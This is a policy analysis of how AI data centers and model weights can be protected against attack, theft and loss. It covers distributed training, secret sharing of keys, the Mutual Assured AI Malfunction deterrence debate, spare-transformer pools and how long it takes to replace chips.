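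Epoch AI modeled a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of power. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect the sites, and each link would carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Sharing gradients between sites would lengthen a 100-day run by at most about five days.

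Losing one of those sites would remove 3 to 8 percent of the capacity, whereas one strike could stop a 10-gigawatt campus. Yet Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because long links add points of failure and complicate the engineering. Its argument covers power supply and ordinary faults but not attacks. A company worried about attacks might accept those complications sooner.

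### Keeping a finished model running

Serving a finished model is much easier to spread across sites than training one. Each site answers its own requests without exchanging gradients with the others, so failover requires only a copy of the weights and some free accelerators.

The accelerators that serve a model can be split into small groups. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, and a rack of 72 GPUs at Microsoft's Atlanta site has more than 14 terabytes of fast shared memory, so one rack can hold the model and the requests it is processing. After losing a site, an owner could replace its serving capacity with a few racks in each of many places. This wouldn't work for a training run that depends on one tightly connected cluster.

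Training runs can provide the spare racks. Google tested adding learners to a run when accelerators were idle and removing them when other users needed the chips, as might happen between night and day. The run started with four learners and at times had up to sixteen. It finished in 62 percent of the original time, with the same total computing and about the same quality. In an emergency, an owner who trained this way could give a learner's accelerators to customers without stopping the run. Yandex did the reverse, using idle servers for training at night.

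### Copies and thieves

Owners also have to protect the copies of a model's weights that make failover possible from theft. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. It concludes that AI data centers are not on track to resist the most capable states, and that those built outside the West will be especially exposed. Keeping a backup in a distant country may therefore reduce the risk of losing it to a missile strike but increase the risk of espionage.

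The size of a model's weights gives some protection against theft. IAPS points out that nobody can memorize terabytes of weights, and that they are difficult to move unnoticed. At 10 megabits per second, a 2-terabyte model would take more than 18 days to copy out of the building, so an owner can make theft harder by limiting outgoing traffic. But an owner who wants to send the model to safety in half an hour needs a link a thousand times as fast, which a thief could use too. Training across sites also makes it harder to limit outgoing traffic, because pieces of the model leave each site all day as part of normal work.

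Encryption removes most of the conflict for copies that nobody is using, as long as the owner doesn't lose the key along with the main site. To prevent that, the owner can split the key among three offices with the straight-line method that storage systems use to rebuild files from pieces. If the key is 6, the owner draws a line that starts at height 6 and rises by a randomly chosen amount, say 4, at each position. The offices store the heights at the next three positions, which are 10, 14 and 18.

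Any two offices can recover the key, so the owner can lose any one of them. A thief who finds only the 14 learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line through that point. This technique is called secret sharing, and real systems use it with much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around.

A running model is harder to protect because the accelerators need the weights in usable form. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed to protect running models from the most advanced state attackers. Engineers would divide the systems into strictly separated parts and connect some of them through data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. They would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND says owners could build such sites now with proven technology.

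RAND acknowledges that the design is inconvenient because it limits outside connections, makes software hard to change and restricts physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. The design aims to keep a model secret and unaltered, not to protect the building, so the owner of a single secure site could still lose the service to a fire.

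These restrictions also make failover more expensive. An ordinary AI company that loses a site can rent racks from almost any cloud provider and load its weights there. An owner who will run a model only in highly secure buildings has to build a second secure building in advance, with the same software and enough accelerators, and leave part of it idle. It would be cheaper to keep the best model inside the secure site and a smaller or older one ready on ordinary servers elsewhere. Users would get worse answers during an outage, and a thief who broke into the ordinary servers would get only the weaker model.

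## The argument that AI data centers should stay vulnerable

Spreading training over several sites, or putting it behind thick concrete, makes it harder for an enemy to stop, and some writers on AI and national security see a danger in that. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that peace between the great powers may depend on each being able to disable the other's most ambitious AI projects. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

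### From superintelligence to sabotage

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument and answered its critics. The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. If only one state had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that would neutralize a rival's nuclear arsenal. That state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, including its allies.

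Rivals such as Russia could not rely on an American assurance that the system was for peaceful use. Each would see the project as a threat to its survival and would have a strong reason to stop it.

A small lead could grow quickly if AI systems began to design their successors without human help, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for other states to notice and interrupt it.

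The last premise is that interruption is possible. The hardware costs billions of dollars and fills buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. If every government knows that its rivals can disable a project, that should deter it from starting one they would feel compelled to stop.

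In this view, MAIM already exists in a rough form, but states have to maintain it. They should tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, so that a worried government can show alarm without starting a war. They should also let rivals see into their data centers, and they should build those centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

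States should also avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state that hardens its project and dismisses demands for openness would give others "ample confirmation" of hostile intentions. Fire walls and backups of customer records would hardly count as escalation, since neither would keep a project running against attacks by a determined state.

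A defender of the idea suggested in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that states that prefer mutual vulnerability might agree to centralize their computing rather than disperse it, even if technology no longer required centralization. Their sites would then be concentrated, visible and unhardened, the opposite of what a cautious owner would choose.

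### Protecting missiles and protecting cities

During the Cold War, nuclear strategists thought that some defenses made war less likely and others made it more likely. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and each missile can destroy one city. If one country keeps all its missiles at a few exposed bases, a surprise attack could destroy them all, so both sides have a reason to shoot first in a crisis. If it moves 50 to hidden submarines, an attacker can expect to lose up to 50 cities, so protecting the missiles it would retaliate with makes both sides safer.

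Now suppose one side builds a shield over its cities that stops 90 percent of incoming missiles. If it launched a surprise attack, it would lose 5 cities to retaliation instead of 50. Even if it never intends to attack, its rival has to worry that it might. Protecting the cities makes both sides less safe, because the threat of losing them deters each side from attacking.

The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that Russian worries about American missile defense appear to have contributed to Russia's work on weapons that can get around it.

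Under MAIM, states leave data centers exposed to reassure others, as they left cities exposed during the Cold War. But a city would have been destroyed in retaliation for a missile launch, whereas a rival would destroy a data center because of what the data center itself was doing, which is closer to a first strike on missiles. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War balance, which rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. By that reasoning, an exposed data center resembles an exposed missile, because it tempts the rival to attack and gives the owner a reason to finish quickly.

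Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two structures differ. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. In that comparison, the data center corresponds to a weapons factory rather than a missile or a city, and states tend to be alarmed when a rival moves a weapons factory underground.

| What a state protects | Cold War example | Expected effect | When a data center resembles it |
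|---|---|---|---|
| Means of retaliation | Missile submarines | Steadier balance | It runs systems the armed forces need to respond to an attack |
| Hostage | Cities behind missile defenses | Less steady balance | It runs services on which the economy depends |
| Weapons factory | Uranium enrichment plant | Rivals may strike before it is too late | It develops AI that could give one state dominance |

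One campus can fit all three descriptions in the same week. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian uses of AI overlap heavily and often look identical. A thick roof protects bank records and a dangerous training run equally, and a rival looking at satellite pictures can't tell which is underneath.

Fearon also doubts that superhuman AI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand. If he is right, a country can protect itself by making its own nuclear forces harder to destroy, which strategists already regard as stabilizing, and would not need its rivals' data centers to stay vulnerable. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same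 collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still lead to an attack.

### Would sabotage stop a project?

The threat deters only if the attack would work. Wildeford and Delaney note that owners can rebuild a data center or move training elsewhere, and that a motivated state could spread out its computing or build in hardened underground sites. David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In exercises where players acted out a race between the United States and China, the two sides commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed both, but Abecassis had not yet seen it halt AI development. He concedes that the sample is small.

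A delay can still matter if it is longer than the leader's lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A gigawatt site takes at least a year to build, so a country that lost its only suitable training site would probably lose a lead of that size. If the run could continue at other sites, the attack would only slow it, and the country would keep most of its lead. Training methods that allow this, such as Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, therefore weaken MAIM.

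Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't have to stop a determined state to be useful. The threat would force that state to spend money on protection instead of research, and might steer it away from the riskiest methods, especially a recursion. Abecassis doubts that delay alone would discourage a government that expected to win world dominance. If it didn't, rivals would have to threaten things other than AI projects, which would make a wider war more likely.

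### What rivals can see

A secret project would escape the threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think hidden or widely distributed computing might let a project proceed in relative secrecy, and that rivals could misjudge even a visible one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise argues that observing rivals' projects is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes.

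Abecassis argues that the original proposal is circular. The threat of attack is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs inspections to identify a dangerous project before it can credibly threaten it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on espionage at first and later to agree on measures such as checks on where chips are. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid.

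In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of IAPS argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want AI companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch their work and interrupt it without missiles. But weaker security would also help those rivals steal the model weights.

### How an attack could escalate

The threat to attack may not be credible, because carrying it out would be so dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than attack. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues had warned in March 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI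 terror", in which each side would watch for a moment of danger that neither could reliably recognize.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. A model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly supports them. Its simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. For illustration, the United States and China might each score 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side then scores higher by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up with 1 instead of 3.

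Two states can thus end up sabotaging each other without a doctrine that prescribes it. But adding the possibility of preemptive strikes made the model less stable, and MAIM relies on that possibility.

The two kinds of deterrence can lead to opposite choices of location. Hendrycks and his coauthors want data centers away from cities so that an attack stays limited. Mueller mentions that a state could instead place likely targets near civilians to make its threat of retaliation more believable. An attacker would then expect a much stronger response, but the residents would bear the risk.

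Mueller thinks that American military power already discourages large, open attacks. Small or deniable attacks are harder to deter because the attacker hopes to avoid being identified. The threat of retaliation against its own AI industry may not deter an attacker either, since a state that is losing the AI race might welcome damage to both sides' industries. Hardening and redundancy work in these cases because they don't depend on knowing who attacked.

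Delaney estimated how likely MAIM is to describe correctly what states will do, using China as the rival. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The combined probability is about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These figures are personal judgments, but they show that a series of fairly likely steps can be unlikely as a whole.

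### Leaving an economy exposed

The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, around 2 percent of the country's GDP, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*. Few governments would willingly leave such a large investment unprotected. A site left vulnerable to reassure China is also vulnerable to everyone else. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

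Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack with better intelligence, continued AI development and broad protection, including hardening, active defense, dispersal and redundancy. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so no single moment would force a rival to choose between striking and submitting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, however fast AI progresses.

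Supporters of protecting data centers admit that it has drawbacks. Mueller notes that a state pays most of the cost up front and that the measures may slow its own AI work. He also lists deliberate vulnerability among the ways to reassure a rival, along with openness and shared technology. But he cautions that reputations change slowly, so a suspicious government may give little credit for restraint.

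A state could try to satisfy both camps by protecting the sites that serve customers and leaving its largest training clusters exposed. Finished models are easy to serve from many sites, and rivals have most to fear from the development of new ones. But this would not work in a recursion, because the AI researchers would be finished models, and racks that serve customers one day could run thousands of automated researchers the next.

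### What the strikes of 2026 add

Wildeford and Delaney wrote that launching missiles at data centers was widely regarded as unacceptable. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have since attacked data centers, but apparently not to stop a bid for superintelligence. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, see Iran's strikes as punishment for American companies and their regional customers, and as a threat of further punishment. Iranian state media said the data center hit in Bahrain had supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. Zelensky described Ukraine's strikes on Yandex as retaliation in kind.

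The retaliation did not stop Russia, which destroyed Datagroup's Kyiv data center eight days after the last Yandex site went down. Each country could hit the other's data centers, and both kept doing so. This is only weak evidence against MAIM, because the two were already fighting a full-scale war and neither was close to superintelligence.

The strikes also provide little evidence about escalation between the United States and China. Ukraine hit data centers inside a nuclear-armed country, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war, and a Chinese attack on an American campus in peacetime could start one.

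Governments under attack have chosen protection, as MAIM's critics would expect. Russia has ordered it, Ukraine has budgeted for it, and the UAE is reportedly redesigning its campus. Their reasons were obvious because enemies had already struck their territory. If the United States or China buried a training site in peacetime, the other would find it much harder to tell why. Vogt and Kollars think that keeping most data centers at home gives both countries some protection against all but the most aggressive attacks. They add that if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses, defense planners will have to consider how to protect them.

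## Spare transformers in the electricity grid

For decades, much of the economy has depended on electric utilities' largest transformers, which cost millions of dollars each. A utility that loses one without a spare may wait more than two years for a replacement. Over the past twenty years, the United States has hardened some of the sites that hold these transformers, set up pools of shared spares, and repeatedly considered a national reserve.

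### Why utilities can't buy them off the shelf

A transformer changes voltage. Power plants generate electricity at up to 34.5 kilovolts. Transformers raise that to between 230 and 765 kilovolts because high voltage wastes less power over long distances. Other transformers lower it again near the customer. The Department of Energy calls a transformer large if it can handle at least 100 megavolt-amperes, roughly the load of a 100-megawatt data center.

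Most large transformers have their own design. Yao and Dvorkin (2026) note in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* that transformers differ in voltage, cooling and the engineering rules they must meet in each jurisdiction. For *Electricity Grid* (2023), utilities told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that a common standard would be very expensive and could mean rebuilding parts of the grid. One utility took about 15 years to complete a long-term purchase contract because its own staff struggled to agree on specifications.

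Moving a large transformer is slow and expensive too. One utility paid more than $400,000 to truck a unit about 275 miles. The largest units travel on special rail cars, and the American electricity industry had ten of these cars in April 2023.

The average wait between ordering a transformer and receiving it rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. The firm's survey for the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, found waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid. By May 2026 the wait for high-capacity units was up to four years, according to PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026). Prices of power transformers rose 77 percent between 2019 and 2025. Utilities told GAO in 2023 that a large one cost up to $10 million.

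Yao and Dvorkin expect the shortage to get worse. If electricity demand grows quickly, they estimate that by 2030 the United States will lack 28.5 percent of the equipment it needs to connect and condition power, which includes transformers, converters and backup power supplies. Trapnell (2026) reports in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* that the gap is nearly 15 percent for transformers alone, and that data centers account for up to two thirds of the expected shortages overall. The forecast is rough because manufacturers keep their production figures private, so Yao and Dvorkin estimated supply from the copper, steel and other materials available. Their estimate leaves out the shortages of factory space and trained workers that manufacturers described to GAO.

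### Hardening under CIP-014

In 2013 an attack on a California substation, a site where transformers connect power lines of different voltages, caused more than $15 million in damage. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, then told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, to draft a standard on physical security. NERC published it as CIP-014 in 2014 and has revised it twice.

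CIP-014 applies only to substations whose loss could destabilize the wider grid. Their owners must plan how to prevent and deal with attacks, and the plan may include spare equipment, so even the hardening standard allows some redundancy. The owners pay, and recover the money from their customers if regulators agree. GAO did not give the number of covered substations or the total cost. All ten utilities in its main group of interviews had hardened their equipment in some way, for example with cut-proof fences, cameras or barriers against gunfire. One that had put bulletproof walls around a transformer said it could not afford to do the same across its whole system.

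In December 2022 an attack on two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power. That month FERC asked NERC whether CIP-014 should cover more sites. NERC advised against it in April 2023 but wanted clearer wording so that owners would assess their risks properly. Bier found that an intelligent attacker turns to whatever the operator has not hardened, which suggests that a somewhat longer list of protected sites would achieve little against a capable attacker. It might still help against vandals who attack the nearest substation.

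### Who shares spares, and who pays

Most of the utilities GAO interviewed keep spares of their own. Some spares sit in storage, while others are in use on the grid, which could operate without them. A utility can also move a transformer from a less important substation. But some utilities told GAO they couldn't afford even one large spare, which is the main reason to share spares.

| Program | How it works | When members can use it | Members |
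|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) | Members keep an agreed number of transformers and must share them | After terrorism, if the president declares an emergency | 57 owners, March 2023 |
| RESTORE | Members identify equipment they could supply to one another | After a disaster or physical attack | 18 companies with 40 utilities, October 2022 |
| SpareConnect | An online network puts owners in touch, and they negotiate terms themselves | After an emergency or unusual failure | 120 owners, March 2023 |
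| Grid Assurance | A company buys and stores spares for subscribers | After attacks, earthquakes, solar storms or severe weather | 31 companies in parts of 28 states, March 2023 |

STEP is a program of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities. In September 2006, FERC gave STEP's members blanket permission to transfer transformers under the program, according to a petition by Avangrid, which owns two New York utilities. Members therefore don't have to ask FERC during an emergency. Similarly, Ukraine's ministries could copy data abroad because parliament had already changed the law.

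Six utility groups launched Grid Assurance in 2016 to keep spare transformers for subscribers. Kentucky Power's *Verified Application*, which asked state regulators in 2018 for permission to join, explains the pricing. Subscribers pay a yearly fee that covers their share of storage, upkeep, depreciation and interest, plus a return for Grid Assurance's owners. After a qualifying disaster, a subscriber can buy a spare for what Grid Assurance originally paid. Kentucky Power expected a comparable unit to cost more on the open market then, if it could find one at all.

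The fee seems to be small for each subscriber, since Kentucky Power called its projected share "de minimis", or negligible. FERC has ruled that subscribing is prudent, and a utility can apply to recover the cost through its transmission rates, according to slides by Grid Assurance. Electricity customers therefore pay for these spares too.

Kentucky Power argued that mutual aid programs only move existing spares around, whereas Grid Assurance adds new ones. Kentucky Power had a stake in the argument because its parent company expected to become Grid Assurance's largest owner, but the distinction is sound. An agreement to lend spares is mostly an operating procedure, and it adds redundancy only when it makes members buy more equipment, as STEP sometimes does.

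GAO found that members of programs for sharing spare transformers were mostly large investor-owned utilities. None of the cooperatives or city-owned utilities it interviewed had joined one. Some worried about the cost and paperwork, and others had never heard of the programs. The sample was small, but the lack of participation matters because a small utility can own a substation whose failure would cause a large outage.

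### The arithmetic of a shared spare

Suppose ten owners each depend on one $10 million transformer, and each has a 2 percent chance of losing it in a given year. If each buys its own spare, together they spend $100 million. If the losses are independent, there is an 81.7 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) that the owners lose no transformers in a year and a 16.7 percent chance (10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹) that they lose exactly one. A single shared spare, at $1 million per owner, is therefore enough in more than 98 percent of years.

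Suppose each owner's risk is still 2 percent a year but comes entirely from one cause that destroys all ten transformers together. The owners then need no spares in 98 percent of years, and in the other 2 percent they need ten and have one.

| Shared spares | Total cost | Share of losses covered, if independent | Share of losses covered, if all ten fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 91% | 10% |
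| 2 | $20 million | More than 99% | 20% |
| 10 | $100 million | 100% | 100% |

Full protection against a common cause that destroys all ten owners' transformers at once costs as much as ten separate spares, so sharing saves nothing. Real risks combine independent losses with common causes, and even a rare common cause can dominate. For example, each owner might have a 2 percent chance a year of losing its transformer independently, with a 0.5 percent chance a year of an attack that destroys all ten. The attack would then account for nearly three quarters of the expected losses that one shared spare can't cover.

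STEP and Grid Assurance reserve their spares for disasters likely to disable several transformers at once. Kentucky Power planned to handle ordinary breakdowns from its own stock or that of its sister companies. The two pools therefore can't rely on anything like the 1.6 percent in the example. Their members are in many parts of the country, so one storm or earthquake should affect only a few, but an attacker could choose targets in several regions.

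Long lead times also weaken a pool, because once its spare is used, the pool is empty until a replacement arrives. In the example, if a new transformer takes six months, the ten owners have a 10 percent chance of losing another while they wait. If it takes two years, the chance is 33 percent, and the pool would need a second spare to offer the protection that one gives with a six-month wait.

Utilities told GAO that a spare next to a working transformer faces the same threats and needs the same walls. Location mattered for OVH's backups in Strasbourg for the same reason. Grid Assurance keeps its spares in warehouses away from its subscribers' substations.

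Utilities may still have to manage without a replacement. If an owner's spares policy could leave the grid without a major piece of equipment that takes a year or more to obtain, reliability standards require grid planners to study how the system would perform without it, both in normal conditions and after certain further single failures. PJM (2026), which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, asks transmission owners for the data it needs for these studies. The results can show which owners most need a spare.

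### The national reserve that nobody built

In July 2015 the Department of Energy's *National Power Transformer Reserve* (2015) asked for comments on a federal stock of transformers. Congress ordered a plan later that year. The department's March 2017 report recommended relying on voluntary industry programs and existing standards instead of a federal stock. Grid Assurance (2017), which would have competed with a federal reserve, welcomed the decision.

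Most of the utilities and manufacturers GAO interviewed also saw problems with a federal reserve. Large government orders would lengthen the wait and raise prices for other buyers. The reserve would need many different transformers to fit networks across the country, and officials would have to decide who got one when several utilities lost transformers. Some utilities thought it would duplicate the industry's pools, though small utilities outside those pools had less reason to think so. Some small utilities suggested a federal stock of mobile substations, which fit on trailers and could supply power until a permanent replacement arrived.

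In 2021 Congress asked for another assessment by May 2022, but the department had not finished it by July 2023. GAO then recommended that the department write plans, with deadlines, for easing the supply shortage and helping more utilities join the sharing programs. According to GAO, both recommendations were still open in May 2026, although the department was studying common transformer designs and preparing a website on interchangeable equipment. In late 2025 the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* called again for a strategic reserve of key grid components, this time partly to protect data centers.

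Taxpayers have therefore funded studies but no transformers. The objection that a reserve would strain the market is stronger now than in 2017, when transformers were cheaper and lead times were shorter, so governments would do better to build reserves before a shortage begins.

### What carries over to accelerators

Spare accelerators should be easier to share than spare transformers in one respect, because they are standard products. A current NVIDIA rack works in any building with enough power and the right cooling, whereas a spare transformer fits only part of the grid. Accelerators are also much easier to transport, and often they don't have to be moved at all, because an AI company can send its model weights to the spare machines over a network.

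Accelerators become obsolete much faster than transformers. A well-maintained transformer lasts many decades, so a spare can be stored for years and still be nearly as useful as a new one. Yandex's best supercomputer fell from 19th to 101st in the world rankings within five years. If a transformer lasts 40 years and an accelerator 5, a spare transformer loses about 2.5 percent of its price each year and a spare accelerator 20 percent. Spares for all $30 billion of computing hardware in a gigawatt site would therefore lose $6 billion a year. Grid Assurance can sell spares before they become obsolete or their warranties run out, but a stock of accelerators, such as a national chip reserve, would have to do so far more often.

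Owners also try to keep their accelerators busy, apart from a few standby machines that replace failed ones. An unused transformer costs its owner storage and interest, while an unused accelerator also costs the income it could earn. The grid's running spares are therefore a better model for accelerators than spares kept in a warehouse. If AI companies pooled accelerators that normally do research, they would have to specify in their contract who gives up machines, when, and at what price, as STEP and Grid Assurance do in theirs.

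The arithmetic of pooling spare transformers is harder to apply to AI data centers. Pooling works best when many owners each face a small, independent risk, but only a few companies own gigawatt campuses. An enemy that attacks one campus because it does AI work has the same reason to attack the others.

### Waiting for power equipment after a loss

Waiting for transformers can also delay the rebuilding of an AI data center, so an owner who saved every chip might have nowhere to run them. Yury Dvorkin, quoted by Trapnell, said developers can finish a data center and still have no way to connect it to the grid. In 2025 the average wait for a new transformer was 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. Some of the sites Epoch AI tracked went from the start of construction to a full gigawatt in less time.

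Spare transformers are cheap for an AI company, though. Ten 100-megavolt-ampere units would carry roughly a gigawatt and, at $10 million each, would cost $100 million, about a quarter of one percent of the cost of a $38 billion site. Even if prices have doubled since GAO's interviews, the owner would pay about half a percent of the site's cost to avoid what could be the longest wait in rebuilding.

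Other electricity customers would bear some of the cost. Dvorkin said that utilities have to outbid other buyers for scarce transformers, including well-funded data center developers, and that the premium they pay ends up on household bills. If every AI company bought a full set of spares, the queue for transformers would grow, as GAO's interviewees feared would happen with a federal reserve. AI companies could limit the effect by sharing spares, which is easier at their new sites than in utility networks that go back decades. A company planning five campuses can specify the same transformer for all of them and keep one set of spares, stored at a distance from all five.

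## How irreplaceable chips change the choice

Spare accelerators cost far more than spare transformers, and a company that loses a campus may have to wait for new chips even if it can afford them. An American company might wait a little over a year, while a Russian one might never get them. A longer wait strengthens the case for protecting the chips beforehand.

### Why money alone doesn't bring the chips back

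Few companies sell AI accelerators. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* ranks five of them by H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 GPUs that would match a chip's peak speed. In the last quarter of 2025, NVIDIA shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents, about 65.5 percent of the five companies' total, and Google came second with 976,000. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of these chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

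NVIDIA and its suppliers could replace the chips at even the largest site fairly quickly if they had no other customers. By Epoch AI's latest count, the largest site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which has overtaken New Carlisle with 1,246 megawatts. Colossus 2 holds about 1.475 million H100 equivalents, half of what NVIDIA shipped in that quarter.

However, other customers have already claimed most of the output. NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 percent in a year. It had also committed to buy $390 billion of parts and factory capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Multiyear memory deals account for most of the increase, and only $69 billion of the total falls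 due by late January. NVIDIA is also paying for more factory capacity, including deals worth nearly $3 billion with the chip packaging company Amkor, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. The added capacity will help buyers in later years more than an operator that needs to replace a lost site now.

A company that needs chips quickly can try to rent them instead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a rich company can outbid many smaller users. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older Memphis site with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But renting leaves fewer chips for other users. By May, the hourly price of a GPU had risen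 about 30 percent in the year.

Export controls can make lost chips hard to replace. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, and Chinese factories can't yet make up the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. At its late-2025 pace, Huawei would need almost three years to make enough chips for a site like Colossus 2.

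Russia is worse off because it has no comparable chip industry. Yandex's supercomputers run on NVIDIA A100s, which the Council on Foreign Relations says Russia can't easily replace. Even ordinary servers are hard to find there. The Insider reports that Yandex's other equipment could take up to six months to arrive, and that market participants thought it would be nearly impossible to buy servers in volume before the end of 2026.

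### How long rebuilding takes

An owner can order chips, put up a building and arrange a power supply at the same time, so the replacement time is roughly the longest of the three waits. Which one is longest depends on the country.

| Owner's position | What is likely to take longest | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| American company with chips on order | Building and power | Colossus 2 reached 239 megawatts 8 months after land clearing began, and 946 after 15 |
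| Chinese company using Chinese chips | Chips and memory | Huawei's buildings at Horinger take about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation |
| Russian company under sanctions | Accelerators | Up to six months for other equipment; no dependable source of accelerators |

The first two examples come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Huawei Horinger*. Colossus 2 is close to the best case. SpaceXAI built next to an existing building and installed its own gas turbines to get power quickly.

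Many projects run late. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (January 2026) reported that Meta's Prometheus campus would pass 1,360 megawatts by late 2026. Epoch AI's current figure is 676 megawatts for the campus's computers, or about 810 with the usual allowance for cooling and other equipment. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), about 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May, mainly for lack of power, and only about 1 percent of existing space was available.

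China could also make the wait longer for an American owner. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 warning from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone found that many data center components come mostly or only from China and are on back order for years. It expected China to delay deliveries further if the United States seemed close to superintelligence. Replacement times from a calm year may therefore underestimate those in a conflict.

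### How much capacity one site holds

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, whose computers can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The five largest account for 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the tracked sites held about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. If computing capacity is proportional to power, the five largest sites hold about 13 percent of the world total, with a range of 8 to 22 percent. All five are in the United States, so their share of American capacity is higher.

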